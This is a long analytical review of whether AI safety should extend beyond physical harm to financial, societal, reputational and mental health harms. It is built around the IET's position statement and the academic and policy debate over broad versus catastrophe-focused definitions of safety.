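# Whether AI safety should cover financial, societal, reputational and mental health harms, and how developers report them

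## The engineers' proposal and the terms it uses

AI safety is the work of preventing and limiting harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments, companies and researchers all use the phrase, but they don't all mean the same harms. Some mainly mean catastrophes, such as an engineered virus or a machine that nobody can control. Others also include harms such as a hiring tool that discriminates or a chatbot that leaves an unhappy user worse off. In *AI safety*, a briefing for the UK Parliament, Rough (2026) calls the concept emerging and notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are.

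The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body with over 158,000 members, takes a side in that disagreement in a two-page paper, *The Institution of Engineering and Technology's position statement on AI*. The IET sees evaluating the finished product, to make sure it is safe, effective and fit for purpose, as a key challenge that holds AI back. Standards recommend how to develop a product and hand it over to the user, but few cover how to document whether it works and is safe. The IET expects developers to prove that their product is fit for purpose and has "no unintended consequences", and it wants further guidelines and standards for how they report this. It adds that safety and risk assessment "must go beyond the physical" and include financial, societal, reputational and mental health risks, "amongst other harms".

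The IET offers little evidence for any of this. It names no standard that falls short and no case of harm. Its figures are mostly about skills and information. For example, 46% of employers who expect AI to be important to them say their senior managers do not understand it. The IET also wanted to fund the new standards with money that would otherwise go to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because it thought LLMs gave little return. That judgement looks worse now. By November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was warning in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the most capable models were advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. The two safety proposals do not depend on the funding argument, and better models make them more pressing.

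The position statement is undated. It mentions new data centres "outlined in the manifesto pledges", which suggests that the IET wrote it in the months after the UK general election of July 2024. By early February 2025 the IET was repeating its call for a "better, broader" definition of safety in *Spending Review 2025* (2025), a paper on public spending. The statement therefore most likely dates from the second half of 2024, though January 2025 is possible.

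The IET has since repeated both proposals. It responded to a government call for evidence on the AI Growth Lab, a planned scheme for trying out AI products under modified rules. The response probably dates from around January 2026, the month that the Royal Academy of Engineering gives in *Engineering Responsible AI* for its own response to the same call. The IET's response includes the four harms in a formal recommendation, whereas the position statement mentions them only in its introductory text. The IET asked again for a broader definition in its *Response to the AI Healthcare Commission Consultation*, which it files with its 2026 submissions.

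### What engineers mean by safety

The IET used to write about AI safety more narrowly. *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, a short paper from 2022, dealt with functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its electronic and programmable safety systems working correctly. It mentioned privacy and fairness as legal and ethical considerations for people who build such systems. The terms used in this tradition help show how far the later proposal departs from it, and a fatal accident illustrates most of them.

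In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. *AI Safety* (Habli and McDermid, 2024), an article for safety engineers, describes the crash. The car's software, which relied on machine learning, misclassified Herzberg and misjudged her path. By the time it predicted a crash, it was too late for the car to avoid it automatically.

Her death is the harm, and the misclassification is a hazard, meaning a system state or output that could lead to harm. Many hazards cause no harm, for example because the road is empty or a driver brakes in time. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so a small chance of death and a high chance of a bruise can both deserve attention.

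Engineers then ask whether the risk is acceptable. They define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, so a safe system may still hurt someone. The IET reads Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 as applying to autonomous and AI-based systems and creating a duty to reduce the risk of harm to "as low as reasonably practicable". A firm normally shows that it has done so by following good practice recognised by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. According to the IET, the HSE has recognised no such practice for these systems, which leaves developers without a benchmark. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in the UK's framework, the first of which is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The limits are therefore unsettled even for bodily injury, without considering financial or reputational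 harm.

All this is hard to reconcile with the demand that developers prove their product has "no unintended consequences". An unintended consequence is any effect that the developer did not aim at, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. Nobody can prove in advance that a product will have none, so a reporting standard could not sensibly require such proof. Habli and McDermid point out that absolute prevention is rarely possible, which is why safety work turns to risk. The IET's reliance on "reasonably practicable" suggests a milder reading, in which developers search for side effects, reduce the risks they find and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A reporting standard could require that.

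Engineers treat safety as a property of a whole system in use, which is relevant to the IET's interest in the final product. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), a draft paper by a University of York group that includes Habli and McDermid, uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition of a system as a "combination of interacting elements organized to achieve one or more stated purposes". Safety emerges from how those elements work together, so checking each one alone cannot establish it. On this view, it is meaningless to call a set of training data "safe" without saying what the data is for.

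The Tempe crash supports them. US accident investigators found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system. Uber's safety culture had also made operators more likely to trust the car too much. Testing the software alone could have caught the misclassification, but not the operator's inattention or the problems with Uber's safety culture. Evaluating a finished product therefore means evaluating it for a stated use, by stated people, in stated conditions. This is manageable for a car or a scanner but much harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because its developer cannot list everything people will do with it.

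### Why the usual list is physical

Harm in engineering has traditionally meant damage to health, property or the environment. Fearnley and colleagues give several reasons. Almost everyone agrees that injuring people or wrecking their property is bad, so regulators could act on physical harm without taking a political side. Physical damage is also usually visible, so it is easier to measure. And the traditional definition matches what most people mean by "safe".

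System safety became widespread as a specialist field between the 1950s and the 1980s, in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The systems then followed fixed rules, served one domain each and had few links to one another. A reactor control system could kill people, but it could not cause them distress through insults or financial harm by refusing them loans. The engineers argue that a list of physical harms worked well because it covered most of the harm these systems could do.

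The list of harms that safety covers has changed before. Habli and McDermid say that environmental damage was added in recent years because of the climate crisis. The status of psychological harm is less clear. In their 2024 article, they count it, along with physical harm, as part of safety's traditional focus. A year later, writing with Fearnley and colleagues, they call it peripheral, noting that engineers do study overload and fatigue, but often because an overloaded pilot reacts slowly and may crash. The later account describes practice more precisely, since engineers treat distress mainly as a cause of injury and seldom as a harm in itself.

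The wider profession's current wording goes somewhat further. The Engineering Council's *Statement of Ethical Principles* (2026) states that engineers should put "the safety and wellbeing of people and planet" at the forefront of their decisions. Wellbeing covers more than avoiding injury, but the Council names it alongside safety rather than as part of it.

### Accidents, attacks and products that do not work

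Habli and McDermid describe a traditional division in engineering between safety, which is freedom from accidental harm, and security, which is protection from malicious harm. Safety engineers analyse hazards, while security engineers draw "attack trees", diagrams of the routes an attacker could take. The division has weakened as more machines have gone online, and AI weakens it further. For example, someone can make an autonomous car misread a stop sign by putting small stickers on it. The attack is deliberate, but a resulting collision would injure people just as an accident would.

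According to Rough, the UK government takes AI safety to cover harms "whether accidental or deliberate". The IET tends towards the same view, and wrote in 2022 that "a system has to be secure to be safe". In its spending and healthcare papers, the IET asks for a broader definition of safety in the middle of passages about cyber attacks. It has therefore used "broader" in two senses, to include more kinds of harm and to include more kinds of cause. Someone could accept either without the other, for example by counting sabotage of a power grid as a safety matter but not damage to a person's reputation.

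Safety also differs from fitness for purpose, which means evidence that a system does what it is meant to do, for its intended users and conditions of use. A driverless car that never leaves the garage is safe but useless. The IET's healthcare response gives a possible example of the opposite, a product that works but still does harm. Some hospitals gave doctors an AI system to help them spot abnormalities during colonoscopies. When those doctors later worked without it, their detection rate was 20% lower than before they started using it. The study was observational, so something other than the software may explain part of the fall. But if the doctors did lose skill through relying on the tool, testing the tool's accuracy would not have shown it. In the same response, the IET asks for a body to judge usefulness, usability and value to the health system "in addition to" safety and efficacy,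 which separates these concepts more clearly than its position statement did.

### The four added kinds of harm

The IET names its four kinds of harm without defining them. The definitions here follow common usage.

Financial harm is a person's or organisation's loss of money, income, credit or property value. The IET's example is a glitch in ordinary software at Barclays Bank, which from 31 January to 3 February 2025 left businesses unable to process payments and put self-employed people at risk of fines for late tax returns. An AI system that failed in the same role could cause the same harm.

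Societal harm is damage to groups, institutions or social conditions, and some authors call it systemic harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about AI tools that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). Each prisoner may have his own complaint, but the pattern across the group is a further harm that nobody could find by looking at a single case.

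Reputational harm is damage to how others regard a person or an organisation, but the IET does not say whose reputation it means. The same committee took evidence on AI-made sexualised images of women and girls, which can damage the reputation of the person pictured. A company's risk register is more likely to list damage to the company's own reputation. A developer could therefore write only about bad publicity for itself in a "reputational risk" section and still claim to have done what the IET asks.

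The fourth kind is mental health harm, which causes or worsens a mental illness or a suicidal crisis. It is the serious end of psychological harm, which includes any mental suffering or distress, from passing upset to illness. A chatbot that insults a user may cause psychological harm, and if its replies deepen that user's existing depression, it has caused mental health harm. The IET refers only to mental health, so on a strict reading its list excludes ordinary distress, though "amongst other harms" could cover it. Privacy would also have to fall under that phrase, since the IET does not name it among the four.

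Financial, societal, reputational and mental health harms can overlap. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also heard of AI systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. A flagged worker may lose standing with colleagues, then wages, then sleep, and if the system flags one ethnic group more than others, the harm is also societal. The new categories also overlap with the older ones, such as health. Habli and McDermid imagine a health screening system that performs as well overall as the service it replaces but does worse for patients with dark skin. The result is both discrimination and undetected disease, so an assessor could class it as a health harm by its final outcome or a societal harm by its pattern. Anyone who adds up harms across the categories needs a rule for such cases to avoid counting some people twice.

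### Three questions in one proposal

The IET moves in a few lines from the reporting of fitness for purpose to the assessment of risk and the scope of safety. That runs together three questions:

1. What should the word "safety" mean?
2. Which harms should developers assess?
3. Which of their findings should developers report, and to whom?

Fearnley and colleagues would reserve the term "safe AI" for systems that limit physical and psychological harm, and use "ethical AI" for a larger group of concerns that includes social, political and economic harms. Under these definitions, a hiring tool could be safe but unethical. Its developer might still have good reason to test it for discrimination, and a regulator could still require the test, but as a matter of ethics rather than safety.

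Someone may also consider damage to public trust in elections a safety matter yet doubt that the maker of one chatbot can measure its share of the damage. That person would accept the wide definition but leave assessment to public researchers. What a developer should report may also differ from what it should assess. A developer may need to study a weakness that attackers could exploit but tell only the regulator, since publishing the details would help the attackers. Some harms come to light only after release, and a duty to report them would apply even if nobody could have assessed them beforehand.

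The IET does not make clear whether developers should report on all four added harms or only consider them. Its web summary, the *Artificial intelligence (AI) policy position paper*, repeats the call for reporting standards and the "better, broader definition" but leaves out the list of harms.

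## Arguments over whether safety means every harm or the gravest ones

The IET uses "safety" in a wide sense without arguing for it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should cover every harm that AI systems cause, from biased lending to machines that nobody can control. Many who disagree with them work on catastrophic risk, the risk of very large-scale harm such as mass death or human loss of control over AI. They worry that if "safety" covers everything, work on the worst dangers will be overlooked.

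### The case for counting every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which research projects belong to the field of AI safety. That is not the same as asking whether a particular product is safe. They think it has practical effects all the same, because the borders of a field influence who gets funding, who works together and which experts governments consult. They compare three answers:

- On the "Safety Conception", a project belongs if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, whatever kind of harm that is.
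- On the "Catastrophic Conception", it belongs only, or mainly, if it aims to prevent catastrophes from future systems.
- On the "Engineering Conception", it belongs if it applies the methods of safety engineering, such as hazard identification and risk analysis, to AI.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if it were put to them, but often talk and act as though one of the other two were true. The AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, says it exists mainly because powerful AIs with the wrong goals may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. The IET's proposal looks closest to the Engineering Conception. It covers many kinds of harm but would deal with them through standards, product evaluation and risk assessment.

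Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that a good concept of AI safety should explain what the field's typical projects have in common and help to reduce the harm that AI causes.

They think the Catastrophic Conception does badly on explanation because much of the field's central work has no special link to catastrophe. Adversarial robustness, a system's resistance to inputs designed to fool it, is as much an issue for today's systems as for future ones. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from, and a definition that covers only the bomb-making instructions hides this shared cause. The problem with the Engineering Conception is that it leaves out philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power, as well as proposals to license the most powerful models, since neither is engineering.

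For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects by how much they are expected to reduce harm from AI, and governments consult its members according to how much they know about reducing harm. The second does the same but considers only catastrophes from future systems. The third considers all harms but only engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first community to reduce harm most, because the other two exclude some useful projects and experts without assessing them.

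Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that a safety community concerned only with catastrophe would engage in gatekeeping. Experiments on existing systems are easier to do and check than work on systems that nobody has built, but that community would count them as safety research only if the researchers also claimed that the lessons will carry over to future systems. In practice, only researchers who already accepted the catastrophic framing would make that claim, so two teams could run similar experiments and only one would be counted as doing safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and they want funders to support work that never mentions catastrophe.

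Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wide definition still leaves out questions about power and legitimacy, justice for people AI has already harmed, and transparency as a value in itself, because none of these is mainly about reducing harm. This affects the IET's "societal" category. If a government office used an accurate and unbiased system to decide benefit claims without legal authority to do so, that would be a serious problem, but it might not be a harm in their sense.

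### Whether merit can be compared

Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that catastrophe would get less attention in the all-harms community. They argue that it would lose only its automatic priority, and that work on catastrophe would still come first if it reduced harm more than other work. They suspect that it reduces harm less, which would make the catastrophe-only community the less safe of the two, but they offer no calculation to support this suspicion.

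Their reply depends on being able to compare projects that address very different harms. With about eight billion people alive, a project that cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. Another project might spare 100,000 people from being wrongly refused a mortgage. Ranking the two requires deciding how many wrongly refused mortgages are as bad as one death, and having confidence in the one-in-a-million figure. If the true figure is one in a billion, the extinction project would save eight lives on average, and nobody has data that could distinguish between the two figures.

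Comparing harms of different kinds is probably easier than estimating the probability of an unprecedented disaster. Courts already make some of these comparisons, if crudely, when they award money for injuries and ruined reputations, but there is no similar scale for a loss of trust in elections.

This weakens the argument from the three communities. A community that always picks the most effective project will, almost by definition, reduce harm most. A real community has to guess which project that is, and it may well favour whatever it can measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count ease of assessment in favour of work on existing systems, but it could also bias a broad field towards present harms, whether or not those deserve priority.

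The catastrophe-only view faces the same problem, because it also ranks harms but fixes the ranking in advance. If nobody can compare the harms, nobody can show that extinction should come first. A funder could avoid comparing different kinds of harm by giving each kind its own budget and comparing projects only within it, though it would still have to decide how much each kind gets. A developer assessing a single product has less difficulty, because it can describe each kind of risk separately without adding them up.

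Harding and Kirk-Giannini also assume that harms left out of the field will get less attention. But other fields could address those harms, just as oncologists treat the cancers that heart surgeons don't. The argument works only if money and access to government go to work labelled "AI safety". That is plausible, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not try to measure it.

### The case for putting catastrophe first

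Advocates of the narrower view point to the scale of the gravest harms. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) quotes the statement and cites a survey of machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. If all of those outcomes meant extinction, that would be 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone could plausibly blame on hiring tools or chatbots. The 5% is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it would have to be too high by a very large factor for the risk to be negligible.

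The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse an outcome would be, the more unlikely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was replying to an editorial in which the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. His principle is a good reason not to ignore the risk of extinction, but it does not show that this risk should come before everything else or that other harms fall outside safety.

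*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that the field should be broad because safety engineering has always progressed step by step. Early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. But aviation could learn from its crashes because people were able to investigate them. If people permanently lost control of AI, there might be no second attempt. This irreversibility seems the best reason for giving catastrophe special treatment, and the aviation history does not answer it, though the paper accepts that AI presents fundamentally different challenges. Irreversibility does not neatly separate catastrophe from the IET's four harms, however, because a suicide is also permanent for the person who dies and for their family, unlike a lost payment that a bank can refund.

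Advocates also say that the gravest risks get too little attention. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites a 2016 survey in which most of the responding researchers expected high-level machine intelligence within a century, and concludes that "some immediate research attention" to the risks is prudent. It also argues that AI could threaten humanity's existence without reaching human level. A company whose chatbot defames somebody may face a lawsuit and bad headlines, but nobody can sue over human extinction. Ordinary commercial incentives therefore do more to control the smaller harms, although the harms that companies have already caused show that these incentives are not enough.

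The last reason is that a field needs a clear task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about extinction for well over a decade, wants separate names for "having AIs not kill everyone" and having banks' AIs make fair loans. He told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that different problems usually need different thinking. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, was milder, telling Albergotti that people worried about deepfakes should say "deepfakes".

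David Krueger, a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that researchers adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make concern about extinction respectable by including things like self-driving cars that don't crash. He says this worked well enough that the phrase lost its original focus, and the people mainly worried about extinction later needed a new one, "AI existential safety". The newer phrase partly answers the complaint about lost focus, because specialists can keep a precise name for their own task whatever "safety" comes to mean. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would still object, because they oppose a separate discipline for existential risk under any name.

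Some work suggests that the two agendas overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of today's AI could make other existential risks worse. If so, even somebody who cared only about catastrophe would have a reason to work on problems such as damage to democratic institutions. The paper leaves estimates of how likely these routes are to later work. Even if it is right, the argument covers only harms large enough to change how a society copes with a crisis, which would include much societal harm but not one person's ruined reputation or missed payment.

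### The objection that safety would come to mean everything

In November 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, complained in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023) that the declaration stretched "safety" beyond catastrophe and threats to life and limb. It now included human rights and the UN's development goals or, in his words, "pretty much all values under the sun". But he also called the existential-risk framing "unduly restrictive" and hoped that this broader use of the word was an admission of that.

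On the same page his colleague Brent Mittelstadt made the opposite complaint, that the summit had defined safety narrowly around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism. He thought this ignored a decade of research on the harms of existing systems. Both could be right, because Tasioulas was describing the broad definition in the declaration and Mittelstadt the narrower focus of the event.

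Albergotti, a technology journalist, developed the worry about breadth a few months later. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, divide this worry into fears that the field will take on too much work and that the word "safety" will become vague. Albergotti's best-known point is a comparison with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that protects workers from physical harm. He asks readers to imagine that OSHA also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs, check that products were safe and cut carbon emissions. He says that no single agency, organisation or profession could do all that, and that the people who guard against AI-made bioweapons probably shouldn't also decide how diverse an image generator's pictures are.

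The comparison is a good argument against one giant regulator but a weaker one against the IET, which asks developers to consider several harms and does not ask one agency to police them all. US employers already answer to agencies other than OSHA for discrimination and pollution, and people don't consider those problems unimportant because OSHA does not handle them. A company could still be overloaded, however. A start-up with five staff cannot study every effect its product might have on society, and the IET's phrase "amongst other harms" sets no limit on what it should consider.

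Albergotti is also concerned about politics. He reports that an attendee at a US advisory committee's discussion of the subject feared that the public would come to see AI safety as "woke AI". Work on bioweapons risks, which both parties can support, would then suffer from arguments about bias and content moderation.

Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, answered him in the same article. She said that the foundational work on safe algorithms, by academics and by companies' trust and safety teams, had always used a broad definition. In her view, the UK was departing from that definition by narrowing safety to technical problems with future systems. She said the US approach included young people's mental health, fraud against older consumers and the surveillance of workers, all of which had some support in both parties. The first two examples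 fall under mental health and financial harm, which are both on the IET's list. The political danger Albergotti describes comes mostly from bias and content moderation, so it is a stronger objection to some of the IET's four harms than to others.

The participants also give different accounts of the history. Albergotti says that for most of the previous decade only a small group used the phrase "AI safety", and they meant catastrophe. Nelson is talking about the work, much of which went on under other names, so both accounts can be true. Neither determines how a standard written now should define the phrase, whatever it meant in 2014.

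Nelson had made a more ambitious argument with the philosopher Seth Lazar in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023. They call the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and say that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it, can limit the dangers of advanced AI. In a passage that Albergotti quotes, they say that unchecked digital technologies serve power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, and that making AI safe includes protecting those values. Tasioulas found this kind of claim too broad. But the case for a sociotechnical approach does not depend on including all those values in safety. The Tempe crash showed that someone who cared only about deaths would still need to look beyond the software.

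Lazar later helped organise a two-day workshop at Stanford in November 2023 that brought together safety researchers and researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes the workshop's aim as reducing both present and future harms from advanced AI.

Some people who worry about present harms do not want them classed as safety issues. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023), of the research institute Data & Society, warns people with these worries to resist the label even when politicians broaden it to include their concerns. The exclusions in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition give this warning some support. If governments discuss AI only under the heading of "safety", they may neglect questions about power and justice that are not questions about harm.

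Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) offers a compromise by treating AI safety as a "boundary object", an idea that different groups can share loosely without agreeing on a definition. That may be enough for a conference or a summit, but a reporting standard would need an agreed definition, because without one, two developers could report on entirely different harms and both claim to have complied.

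### Two kinds of safetywashing

Each side says the other's definition helps companies look safer than they are. Both call this "safetywashing", but they use the word for different things.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that limiting safety to future catastrophes can help companies avoid regulation. A company can speak gravely about the future while resisting rules on the products it sells now. They think the Engineering Conception carries a similar danger, since a company could follow good engineering practice while ignoring research on society or on AI systems that act by themselves.

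The first of these accusations is part of a wider claim that talk of extinction distracts from real harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses each premise of that claim. It grants that executives who oppose regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from present harms, but doubts that talk of extinction is what gives them their influence. It does not accept that such talk caused the investment boom, since the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the rise in concern more simply. It also notes that companies' recent statements show strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brand. This is only mildly reassuring, because a harm that damages the user but not the company's reputation may not get the same attention.

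In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting a more capable model as a safer one. Several of them work at the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement. To test the idea, they gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score based on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then collected the same models' scores on popular safety benchmarks and calculated how closely the two rankings matched.

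Scores on alignment tests often correlated closely with general capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that developers use to test whether a model gives the answers people want, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so these two "alignment" tests mostly measure how capable a model is, and a company could improve its scores on them just by training a bigger model.

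Ren and colleagues want AI safety research to have clearly delineated goals that are separate from making models more capable. Their result does not depend on the kind of harm, so it does not favor a narrow definition of safety, although a wide one does give companies more good qualities to advertise as safety. Alignment is central to work on catastrophe, and the usual tests of it correlated with capability. Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report this correlation, which would suit either definition. They add that a low correlation does not by itself make a benchmark good.

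### What published safety research covers

One factual question in the dispute is whether AI safety research is mostly about extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined this in a systematic review, *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched the academic databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers on AI or machine learning whose titles, abstracts or keywords included words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers up to 1 November 2023, and another 117 by following links from 11 influential works to related papers. After reading titles and abstracts, then full texts, they kept 383.

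They sorted the papers by the source of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning errors that arise when data is messy or unusual. The next largest were lack of monitoring and then system misspecification, which means getting a system's requirements wrong. The smallest of the eight groups, "undesirable behavior", included the papers that discuss existential risk directly. Kasirzadeh later wrote that only a very small fraction of the 383 papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and that about two-thirds proposed or tested concrete fixes.

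This is good evidence against the claim that AI safety research is just research on extinction. It is limited mostly because the search may have missed work on catastrophe. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they included few preprints and nothing from online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place. The search is also three years old and ended less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. They labelled the papers themselves, which they say introduces some bias.

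The review gives the IET less support than it appears to, because its eight categories are mostly technical causes of failure, not kinds of harm. A paper on noisy data might help to prevent a car crash or a wrongly refused loan, and the review does not record which. Nor does it count papers on financial loss, reputations or mental health. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also removed papers that applied only to a single, very specific use of AI, which may well have excluded studies of credit scoring, for example. Their review shows that safety research covers a wide range of technical problems, but it does not establish how many kinds of harm that research considers.

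People who think AI safety should focus on the gravest harms can use the same result. If very few peer-reviewed papers deal with extinction, that is some evidence that researchers neglect it.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Another factual question is whether attention to catastrophe reduces attention to other harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether this happens among the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

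In each experiment, some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. If reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should rate these harms lower than the control group does.

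The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines, in points on each scale, compared with no headlines.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
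| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

"Not significant" here means not significant after correcting for testing many hypotheses at once. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so without the correction a few results would look significant by chance.

Only one result suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, but the difference just missed significance after the correction. The drop did not reappear in the third study, which was larger. Every group in that study, including the one that had just read about extinction, also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

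The experiments are fairly strong evidence of how a single exposure to news affects individual opinion, and they have been popular with people who worry about catastrophe. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog essay, says that Hoes checked the claim of distraction and it "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the complaint is often about money, laws and officials' time, which the experiments did not measure. They also measured the effect of five headlines, not years of coverage.

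*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, interprets the experiments more cautiously, as evidence against the simple claim that individuals get distracted but not as an answer to what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social, political, economic and environmental harms less visible. A government has limited staff, so it could face a trade-off that a survey respondent does not.

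Some evidence also suggests that people who want action on catastrophe would gain from talking about smaller harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Kasirzadeh makes a similar case about institutions, arguing that visible short-term benefits can sustain investment in work on existential risk. These are tactical reasons to define safety widely, and they don't establish which harms are worse.

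### How far the two groups work together

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on social and catastrophic harms to share venues and teams, and to take part in policy discussions together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far the field is from that. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 were purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 mixed. "Safety" here includes robustness and security as well as extinction, so the near-equal totals do not show that catastrophe gets as much attention as social harm.

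Roytburg and Miller then looked at who wrote papers with whom and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Just 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two, so the communities would become more separate if a few well-connected authors left.

The division is real, but the headline figure may exaggerate it. Researchers everywhere mostly write with people in their own specialism. Roytburg and Miller show that the pattern is stronger than chance would produce, but not that it is unusual for two neighbouring fields. They also found that 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both sides. Many people seem to know something of the other field without working with anyone in it.

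They trace the division partly to two arguments. Ethics researchers say that work on extinction takes talent and money away from work on harms that are already happening. Safety researchers say that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. The second complaint is a practical problem for the IET, because a standard for societal harm would have to turn such words into something a developer can check.

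In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) find that ethics research has long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while safety research has mostly tried to anticipate risks from new capabilities. They also find several research problems that the two fields share, and they recommend starting with those without trying to resolve the larger disagreements.

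The groups also differ over methods. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asked experts from both fields about research with human participants. Technical researchers were more likely to undervalue it and worked across disciplines less often. The study also found that structural barriers keep researchers from doing enough of this work, so they rely on simulated users, assumptions or isolated cases. This is a serious gap for mental health harm, because a developer cannot learn whether a chatbot makes people ill by testing the chatbot alone.

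## Which kinds of harm safety engineers can assess

A group at the University of York asks which harms safety engineers have the methods to assess, whereas most of the dispute over how broad AI safety should be is about which harms matter most. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI".

As Habli explains the definition, engineers have to show that the system causes the harm, either directly, as when software steers a car, or indirectly, as when a doctor follows its advice. They also have to ask to whom a risk is unacceptable, and what else is at stake. Habli regards acceptability as a social rather than a technical judgement, and wants the people at risk, or representatives they trust, to take part in it.

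The definition leaves open what counts as harm. In 2024 Habli wrote that AI safety should be "both expansive and specific". It should consider everything from social bias to physical accidents, so that people from many fields can contribute, and build on the specialist methods of safety-critical industries. But he said only that those methods help to control physical and psychological harm, so it is unclear what engineers should do about social bias. In the 2025 version of *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, he keeps the definition but drops the "expansive and specific" passage. He also removes financial harm from his list of wider harms, and now says engineers should bring the harms on that list into safety work "where causally relevant".

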